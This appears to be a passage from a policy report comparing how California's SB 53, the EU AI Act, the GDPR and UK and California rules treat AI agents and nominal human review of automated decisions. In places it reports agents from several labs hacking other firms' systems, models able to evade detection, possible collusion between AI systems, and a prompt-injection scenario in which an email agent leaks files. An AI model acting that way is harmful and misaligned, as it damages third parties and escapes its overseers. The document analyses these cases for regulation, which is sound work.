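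Oddly, the oversight clause covers a model that attacks a power grid on its own initiative, but not one that carries out the same attack, with the same damage, under a criminal gang's close supervision. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers both, because it concerns the model's ability to automate attacks, regardless of who directs them.

Developers also choose their own capability thresholds under the law. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a framework must include the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous models. For SB 53, OpenAI relies on a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which also serves as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers by a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive. At the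 middle tier, a model matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI does not say whether a model that meets only one of these criteria belongs in that tier, and it calls most of the tiers exploratory. In the section on safety measures, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations but does not assign particular safeguards to each tier, whereas its Preparedness Framework does, so the commitments that SB 53 makes binding are vaguer than the voluntary ones.

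Many capable agents fall outside the law because of who built them. Suppose ten people build an agent that probes company networks for weaknesses by adding a loop, a memory and a set of attack tools to an openly available model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They have no duties under SB 53, no matter how long the agent works unsupervised. If they rent a frontier model instead, its developer has duties concerning the model, but the ten people still have none for the agent, because writing software around a model uses no training computation. A laboratory that trained a frontier model and earns $400 million a year would have to publish a transparency report, but not a framework.

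Supporters of size-based triggers can accept all of this and still prefer them. A developer knows its revenue and can estimate its training computation before it starts, so it has little room to argue about whether it is covered. A test of autonomy would need expert evaluators, and METR's three figures for one model suggest that it would leave much more room for argument. Large training runs have also produced the most capable models, which are the most likely to cause harm on the scale that SB 53 addresses. The United States Studies Centre counted only three models over the thresholds, and saw this as protection for start-ups that could not easily afford to comply.

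These are good reasons for a law about catastrophes, as long as the most dangerous models remain the ones that took the most computation to train. If developers learn to get the same abilities from smaller training runs, or by letting a model work longer on each task, the law's trigger will not cover the resulting models. The legislature anticipated some of this and required the Department of Technology to advise it on refining the law's scope as the technology changes (California Legislature, 2025).

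General law can apply to developers that these triggers miss. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Neither claim depends on whether the models were agents or had crossed a capability threshold, and the state could bring both against a company of ten people.

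## How the EU AI Act covers agents without defining them

A ten-person company with no duties under California's law can still have heavy ones under the European Union's AI Act. The Act's computation threshold applies only to models. Duties for AI systems, the finished products that people use, depend mainly on what the system is for. A company has to work out whether its product is an AI system, which rules apply to the model inside, and whether the Act bans what the product does. It then checks whether the product's purpose is high-risk and whether the company must tell people they are dealing with AI.

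### The definition of an AI system

Suppose a company sells an office agent, a language model in a loop with access to a mailbox, a calendar and the customer's files. To be an AI system under Article 3(1), the agent has to be machine-based, as all software is, and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", with no level specified. Nannini and colleagues read that phrase as covering everything from an agent that needs confirmation before each action to one that never does. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so an agent qualifies with or without a memory. Its objectives can be explicit, such as a user's instruction to clear the inbox, or implicit.

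The Act's definition of an AI system excludes much ordinary software because it requires the system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission notes in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that some automated decision-making systems do not meet the definition. A payroll script that pays the same salaries every month presumably doesn't, since it infers nothing.

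Finally, the outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A chatbot's advice can do this once somebody follows it, and chatbots are AI systems too, though Nannini and colleagues see this element as distinguishing agents from models that only produce text. The definition easily covers agents but doesn't separate them from chatbots or spam filters, so it determines very little about which duties apply to agents.

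The AI Act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents, according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site for the Act. The Commission notes that people use the term "agent" inconsistently and broadly agree only that an agent processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, since it usually has some kind of interface, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary" and says the AI Office, its unit for supervising advanced AI, will consider strategies for the risks of agents if necessary.

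### The model inside the agent

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The company that makes the model may not be the one that sells the agent, and each has its own duties. The model's provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

Providers of models that pose systemic risk have further duties. A model enters this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, or if the European Commission designates it. Autonomy and tool use can count towards designation, so the Commission can include a model that is unusually good at running agents even if it is below the computation threshold. California's trigger does not allow this. The Commission gives no figure for how much autonomy would be enough.

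A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers of these models can meet their duties. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, every such provider must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must test a model in the way people will use it, including with tools and surrounding software, and consider whether it learns as it works and whether it might collude with other AI systems. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model's release. The code has providers evaluate autonomy, but autonomy alone does not trigger a safeguard.

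Gardhouse and colleagues write that a provider that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards can create that presumption. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

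The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act reached that far. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) had already reported that legal experts were questioning the extent of the regulators' powers, after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

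The Act would likely be harder to apply to these agents because it chiefly covers providers that place a system or model on the EU market, and the agents did their damage in tests. However, the code of practice also covers decisions about whether to keep developing a model, which come well before release.

### Banned practices

The Act bans some practices for any kind of AI system, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The Commission says providers may have to design safeguards into agents to comply with these bans. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

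Two further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks them if the system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks them if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and lacks safeguards that reliably prevent this. This second criterion is function-based, and terms of use that forbid such images would hardly count as a reliable safeguard. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that added it, left intended purpose as the test for high-risk systems.

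### High-risk status and its exemptions

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

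The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Providers must assess it before they put the system on the market. In the European Commission's reading, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list. An approval button would therefore not take a hiring agent off the list, even though it kept the refund software outside one of the four imaginary rules.

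Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it only does one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment.

Human involvement can count here, but only as evidence that the system's task is this limited. Providers judge for themselves whether their system qualifies, though the Commission wants a narrow interpretation. In the Commission's examples, exempt software may sort school applications by grade applied for but not score or rank them, and may show an official the relevant legal provisions but not recommend an outcome in a particular case. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as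 their performance at work or their economic situation.

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing an agent into parts, each with a harmless job. The Commission's draft guidelines rule this out by treating linked components as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, and they give agentic systems as an example. Another passage, read literally, denies the exemptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not the combination influences a high-risk decision. The drafters probably meant to deny the exemptions only when it does. But if the wording survives, "agentic" will have a legal consequence in guidance on a law that does not define the word.

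The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As far as published material shows, they are still a draft. The consultation ended on 23 July 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) referred to "draft guidance" on 12 November.

### Transparency duties

By contrast, the Commission has finished its guidelines on transparency. It issued them in July 2026, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must make sure they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

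A person's involvement makes a difference here. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists exceptions for tools that help a human representative who gives the final reply, and for internal assistants used by properly trained staff. Customers need no notice if the office agent drafts replies and a clerk sends them, but they do if the agent sends the replies itself. It is less clear whether they need notice when the clerk sends 200 drafts an hour without reading them. Some exchanges between machines that no person sees are also exempt, according to Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026). This could matter for an agent that orders supplies from another company's software.

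### The same agent in three jobs

The provider sells the same office agent software to three customers, stating one purpose for each.

| Purpose | Class | Main duties | Exempt under Article 6(3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting email into folders | Minimal risk | None for sorting; a notice if it also writes to outsiders by itself | Not needed |
| Screening job applicants | High-risk | Risk management, data governance, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, conformity assessment | No, if it evaluates the applicants |
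| Assessing a person's credit | High-risk | The same as for screening applicants | No, because it evaluates the person's finances |

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and will not move if the standards are late again. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

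A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that starts selling its hiring agent in November 2027 could stay outside those rules for years if it makes no significant design changes. That may be hard, because the provider will want to replace the agent's model whenever a better one appears.

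In the credit example, the classification also depends on who receives the loan. Suppose a baker wants to borrow €50,000. If she borrows as a private person, the agent that assesses her is high-risk. If her limited company borrows and she backs the loan personally, the agent isn't high-risk, because the draft guidelines regard the company as the main beneficiary. The classification differs even if the same software reads much the same bank statements and she may lose her savings in either case.

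Who supervises an agent can differ too. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency will be the central authority, but the financial regulator BaFin will supervise a bank's credit agent. If the company that sells the agent also built the model, the AI Office supervises the agent as well. A small firm that builds the same agent on someone else's model would usually deal with a national authority.

### When the provider names no high-risk purpose

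Most providers would rather sell one general agent than three versions. If a provider advertises help with "any office task" and excludes nothing, the European Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses. The provider must then meet the high-risk duties even if most customers only use the agent to sort their email. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules that could reach both providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems. The rule looks too broad for those customers, but the provider can avoid the duties by saying clearly what the agent is not for.

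A disclaimer alone doesn't keep an agent out of the high-risk class if the website shows it ranking CVs. The agent stays out if every document excludes hiring and the other high-risk uses, and the marketing is consistent with those exclusions.

A customer may then use the agent for hiring anyway. Under Article 25(1), a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The employer would have to arrange the conformity assessment and write technical documentation for software it did not build. If the original provider had not excluded any uses, the agent would already have been high-risk, and the provider would have kept those duties. The employer would have had only the duties of a deployer.

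Under the Omnibus, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider must give the employer technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow access for testing. But the provider doesn't have to do any of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The exclusion that keeps the provider out of the high-risk class therefore also leaves the employer without the information it needs to comply. That is fair to a provider that never wanted its system used this way, and it should discourage the employer from such use, as long as the employer realizes that it has become a provider itself.

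An employer might well not notice that it has become the provider of an AI system. Turning an email program into a hiring program used to take engineers, but a personnel officer can now type "Rank these 80 applicants" into an office agent and get the result in a minute. Her employer may then have changed the system's purpose and so become its provider. Or it may only have committed "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the Act's term for a use outside the intended purpose that the provider could have expected. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, in which it will need to specify how much use changes a system's purpose.

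According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, sixteen arbitral institutions told the Commission in July 2026 that its draft risked regulating the wrong actors. The question is whether the institution that administers a case or the tribunal that decides it should be responsible for the AI.

### Do the categories fit agents?

Nannini et al. and Gardhouse et al. agree that most agents are AI systems under Article 3(1), but disagree about how well the rest of the Act works for those agents.

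Nannini and colleagues defend the functional definition, which the legislature chose so that it would not have to rewrite the law whenever the architecture of AI systems changed. Most agents share one basic architecture, they argue, so the architecture reveals little about the risk of any particular agent. The risk depends on the field in which the agent works, what it does to other systems, and whose rights it affects. They therefore tell providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. In their view, a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

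Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the problem to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. An agent's purpose is hard to know in advance because its users can give it almost any task. Classifying the model instead doesn't solve this, because its provider cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone connects the model to particular tools.

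They also doubt that the Act's performance requirements suit agents. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for the right answer, and many tasks people give agents have none. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. Claude found suppliers and managed stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console, but no single answer in either case was wrong in the way a misread number is.

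The hiring and credit versions of the office agent mostly support Nannini and colleagues' argument. The provider knows the purpose, the affected people are easy to identify, and the duties apply whether the product is an agent or a conventional scoring program. Accuracy is a reasonable test for credit, because the bank eventually learns who repaid, but a weaker one for hiring, because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

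An agent that sorts email is harder to classify. Suppose a customer connects it to a jobs mailbox and tells it to put the most important messages first. Applications arrive, and the agent puts the ones it rates strongest at the top. It is now ranking applicants, although the provider sold it for sorting email and nobody at the customer decided to automate hiring. An inventory would reveal the problem only if somebody made it after the customer connected the mailbox, but the provider has to classify the agent before selling it. Nannini and colleagues have the better account of what a classification should look at, but Gardhouse and colleagues are right that much of this information doesn't exist yet when the provider needs it.

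Another weakness is that judging an agent by its purpose overlooks what it can access. An agent that sorts email may also be able to forward and delete it, and a message with hidden instructions could trick it into sending confidential files to a stranger. Its purpose still puts it with spam filters, which Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* gives as an example of unregulated, minimal-risk software. A hiring agent, by contrast, is high-risk even if it can only display a list. This makes sense if the aim is to protect applicants from unfair decisions, but it leaves the email agent's security risks largely to other rules.

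Nannini and colleagues would answer that such rules exist, and that the Act was meant to work alongside them. EU data protection law applies to the personal data in the mailbox, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for many digital products, and the revised Product Liability Directive may apply after harm occurs. If the model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it for loss of control and for its use in cyberattacks. But a smaller model may not have to undergo those tests, and the tests wouldn't reveal the permissions a customer has given the agent.

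## When human approval takes a decision outside automated-decision rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that covers the email agent's mailbox, also has a rule on automated decisions in Article 22. The rule applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human involvement can take a decision outside it. By contrast, a hiring agent stays on the AI Act's high-risk list even when a human is involved.

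Suppose a bank's software scores each loan application and refuses those below a cut-off. The bank then hires a clerk to look at each score and confirm the result. If her confirmation counts as part of the decision, the special duties for automated decisions no longer apply, even if the software, cut-off and refusals stay the same. General data protection duties still apply.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that data protection law can also require such review. The clerk's review may therefore free the bank from having to offer applicants a later review by a person, in which they could have explained what the software got wrong.

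### Three wordings

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can therefore avoid the article by ensuring that any one of them is not met. When the article applies, it forbids the decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

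In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exclude every decision that a person had any part in. For a decision to be excluded, the human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

The UK has since written a similar idea into statute. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there is meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

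The same Act also relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now take most of these decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing this as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British bank therefore has less to gain than a German one from having a person nominally approve decisions, because the duties it would avoid are lighter.

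The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it, so an opportunity that nobody uses would apparently be enough to take the decision outside the rules.

California narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology while drafting its rules. An earlier draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. Technology substantially facilitated a decision if its output was a key factor for the person deciding, as when a reviewer relies mainly on a score. The final rules, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker calls this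 definition relatively narrow in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*.

A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output of automated decision-making technology to decide without human involvement. According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions without such a reviewer must comply with the automated-decision rules from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

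| Wording | Human approval takes a decision out if... | What the organisation avoids |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | the decision no longer rests "solely" on automation, and the approval is more than a token | A ban with three exceptions, and duties to explain |
| UK Act, general rule | the involvement is "meaningful" | Four safeguards, and tighter limits for sensitive data |
| UK Act, intelligence services | a person has an opportunity to intervene | Special rights concerning automated decisions |
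| California, draft | the output is not a key factor in the person's decision | Notice, opt-out and access |
| California, final | the reviewer meets the three-part test | Notice, opt-out and access |

Suppose the clerk understands the score, reads the applicant's bank statements and can reverse a refusal, but in practice gives most weight to the score. California's draft rules would have covered the bank's software, but the final rules do not. Many systems that people call "decision support" are probably used this way.

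### The argument over California's narrower test

The CPPA said it made the change mainly to focus on decisions made without any human involvement, which it considered higher-risk, and to make the rules simpler for businesses to apply. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions, and left open the possibility of revisiting both definitions.

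Supporters of the narrower wording had a reasonable case. Almost all office software helps somebody decide something, and some businesses feared that even the revised rules would cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and programs that calculate routine bonuses. A rule that treats careful review the same as no review also gives a company less reason to pay for careful review. If the clerk catches mistakes, the bank has dealt with part of the problem the rule was meant to address.

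Critics doubted that the rules would separate real reviewers from nominal ones. The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, a summary of public comments with the agency's replies, records several commenters saying companies could certify themselves out of coverage, as some had done under New York City's hiring law. Others pointed out that people tend to over-rely on automated systems. One group asked the CPPA to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, as well as authority.

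The CPPA replied that a reviewer who must analyse an output already needs the time to do so, and that a business claiming a review it does not carry out would be breaking the law. Some businesses thought the test was too strict and suggested requiring only a reviewer who could analyse outputs when appropriate, without reviewing each one. The agency rejected that too, though it said a reviewer need not analyse all the available information.

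California's test is demanding on paper, but the business applies it first. If the bank decides that its clerk passes, it doesn't notify applicants that software is making significant decisions about them. Without a notice, they have little reason to suspect that the clerk is approving the software's decisions without reviewing them. The CPPA is right that a false claim is unlawful even though businesses classify themselves, but someone still has to discover that the claim is false.

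The same appendix records one commenter's objection that the definition could cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The CPPA answered that an agent is covered if a business uses it, without human involvement, to make a significant decision about a consumer. Calling software an agent therefore doesn't affect whether the rules cover it, which fits their focus on who decides.

### When the score is the decision

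The bank's clerk would matter less if the law treated the score itself as the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated it that way in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, the agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

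If that was right, OQ had no way to obtain the explanation that the GDPR requires. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not provide one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court saw a risk that Article 22 could be circumvented in this way.

The Court of Justice found that all three conditions were met. The word "decision", which the GDPR does not define, was broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The calculation was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is therefore already an automated decision, even if a clerk at the bank later decides whether to grant the loan.

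The judgment does not cover scores to which lenders give little weight. If a bank also looks at income and talks to the applicant, and often lends to people with low scores, the score may not be a decision. The agency's duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may know little about. The same score could fall under Article 22 at one bank but not at another. The provider of a general office agent has a similar problem under the AI Act.

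Austria's data protection authority applied the judgment in September 2025, in the case of a man who had sought electricity from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft through an intermediary. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, he applied at 13:25, received a welcome message at 13:29, and was rejected for insufficient creditworthiness at 13:30. The credit agency KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, which meant a 3.53% probability of default within 12 months.

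KSV1870 had described its scores as recommendations that supported its customers' decisions. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, reports that the authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. The authority held that the agency's scoring was an unlawful automated decision and prohibited it from scoring the man for such decisions without his consent. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, said the ruling was not final and expected the companies to appeal.

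Oddly, the authority accepted the supplier's own automated refusals. Unsere Wasserkraft argued that they were necessary for its contracts because it received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and checking them manually at 30 minutes each would take about 18 full-time employees. That staffing figure fits 6,000 applications, which would take 3,000 hours a month, or roughly 167 hours per employee. Checking 10,000 would take 30 employees. But these figures include a manual check of every application. If one in ten fell below the cut-off and staff reviewed only those, 6,000 applications would require 300 hours of work, or about two employees.

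The authority reprimanded the supplier for its lack of transparency, and the supplier still has to explain its decisions and let applicants ask for human review. Such a review can matter. According to PPC Land, KSV1870 recalculated the man's score after he complained and lowered his estimated risk of default to 1.98%, with no obvious change in the underlying data.

### A symbolic review

The Austrian case was easy in one respect, because nobody could have considered an application in the minute between two automatic emails. Amsterdam's Court of Appeal decided a harder case in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that employees on a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court, however, found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was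 much more than a purely symbolic act, so the drivers were entitled to information about how the system had reached its decisions.

It was enough for the court that Uber could not show what the employees had contributed, and it did not need proof that they had ignored the files. This is a sensible way to allocate the burden of proof, since a driver sees only a message that his account is closed, while the company has the logs, the staff and the instructions they were given.

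Companies may also misjudge their own processes without intending to evade the law. The ICO talked to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", and adds that employers did not realise this. The group was small, but their misunderstanding affects how far larger surveys can be trusted.

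In one such survey, 84% of British organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% said they checked them significantly, and only 2% reported no oversight. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment that cites these figures, reports that 1% of UK businesses said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO observes that many organisations instead classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that true automated decisions are rare because people usually remain involved. The recruitment findings suggest that some of these organisations may instead be making automated decisions under a different name.

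A rule can avoid much of this problem by covering tools that significantly influence decisions, whether or not an official approves each result. British government departments have to publish details of algorithmic tools that influence decisions affecting the public in this way. By November 2025 their register listed more than 100 systems, including one that scores the risk of fraud or error in welfare claims. But departments only have to publish a description, and such broad coverage would be harder to defend if the rule required more of them.

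### Seconds per case

How much a reviewer can contribute depends partly on how much time she has for each application. Suppose the bank gives its clerk 400 applications in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. If opening the file and recording the result take 30 seconds, she has 42 seconds to read the bank statements and decide whether the software is right.

She could concentrate on the difficult cases. If she spends ten minutes on each of 20 applications, she has about 44 seconds for each of the other 380, or 14 seconds after the clerical work. That may be a good use of her time if she can tell which 20 need attention, but she will usually have to rely on the software for that too. The bank would need 25 clerks to give every application the 30 minutes that the Austrian supplier assumed.

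Reviewers at the American health insurer Cigna apparently worked far faster. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that company doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The average was this low because doctors signed off refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

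Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, to match diagnosis and procedure codes, and sped up payment for routine tests. It also said patients had already been treated when the review took place. Policyholders sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let other claims proceed, so the reporting does not establish whether Cigna broke the law.

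Cigna needed its doctors' signatures to comply with insurance rules, which in many American states require a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds. The bank, by contrast, would use its clerk's signature to keep a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Both organisations benefit from the signature, however little the signer reads first. Whether Cigna's software was AI hardly matters here, since software that matches two codes can decide a claim just as conclusively as a neural network.

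### Automation bias

More time would help, but people also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they can see evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

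All of these radiologists could interpret the suggestion, examine the scan and disagree, yet they let the machine's mistakes through more than half the time. A reviewer with the same abilities at a California business would probably pass the state's three-part test, and the business would avoid the duties on automated decisions. The experiment was small and took place outside normal clinical work, so the percentages would not carry over to a loan office, but the direction of the effect probably would. The same worry arises when people approve military targets proposed by software.

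In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. He also argued that human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifts blame for the algorithms' mistakes to the front-line staff who approve them. Before a system goes into use, Green wants the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

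Human reviewers can still be useful even if Green's evidence is right. The most experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, which is a valuable improvement if mistakes are serious. But that correction rate is a poor reason to remove an applicant's right to an explanation, because more than half of the mistakes remain and the applicant might find one through the explanation.

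With AI agents, users can also stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) looked at how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval with supervision, which may well be more effective than approving every step automatically.

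Most coding sessions do not involve significant decisions about anyone, but a recruiter could supervise a hiring agent in the same way, watching its progress and able to stop it at any time, without looking at individual applicants. Her supervision would satisfy the British test for intelligence services, since she has an opportunity to intervene. It would fail California's test, which requires her to review the output behind each decision.

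### Testing whether a review is meaningful

An authority can assess whether the bank's clerk is really deciding by looking at four things, which roughly follow the requirements in these laws.

- Authority: whether she can reverse a refusal by herself, and what happens to her if she does so often.
- Information: whether she sees the application and the reasons for the score, or only the score.
- Time: how many cases she handles, and how long she keeps each file open.
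- Overturned outputs: how often her decision differs from the software's.

The bank can document the first two in advance, but a job description that gives the reviewer authority to reverse decisions is weak evidence if her manager questions every reversal. Review time is easy to measure from logs, and extreme values are hard to dispute. A doctor cannot read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but whether 72 seconds is enough depends on the case.

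The overturn rate comes closest to measuring the bank clerk's effect on decisions, and the CJEU relied on similar evidence when it noted how often banks followed a low score. But a low rate is ambiguous evidence of her diligence, as is the bill-paying clerk's unbroken record of approvals. Suppose two banks each handle 1,000 applications, and the clerk at each bank overturns ten results, all of them wrong.

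| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the software | 12 | 100 |
| Wrong results the clerk overturns | 10 | 10 |
| Overturn rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 83% | 10% |
| Wrong results that go out | 2 | 90 |

An authority that required clerks to reverse at least, say, 5% of results would fail both banks, including the one with good software and an alert clerk. The clerks could also reach 5% by reversing some correct results. A high reversal rate doesn't prove that review is meaningful either, because a reviewer may overturn good recommendations out of habit or prejudice.

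To tell the banks apart, someone has to find out how many errors got through. One way is to plant known errors, as in the test of the bill-paying clerk. Another is to have a second person decide a random sample of the approved cases without seeing the score or the clerk's answer. In a sample of 200, that person would typically find about 18 wrong results at Bank B and none at Bank A. This works only if people can recognise a wrong result from the file, which is easier for a misread salary than for a prediction about whether someone will repay.

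The few days' work needed for such a check would cost little compared with the clerk's salary. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the basic data protection principles, so it is fair to expect a bank that relies on its clerk to have these figures. California's CPPA, by contrast, deleted from its draft rules a passage on evaluating the need for human involvement as part of a risk assessment, and a business that considers its reviewer good enough has no specific duty to measure what she catches.

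## When employers decide whether a hiring law covers them

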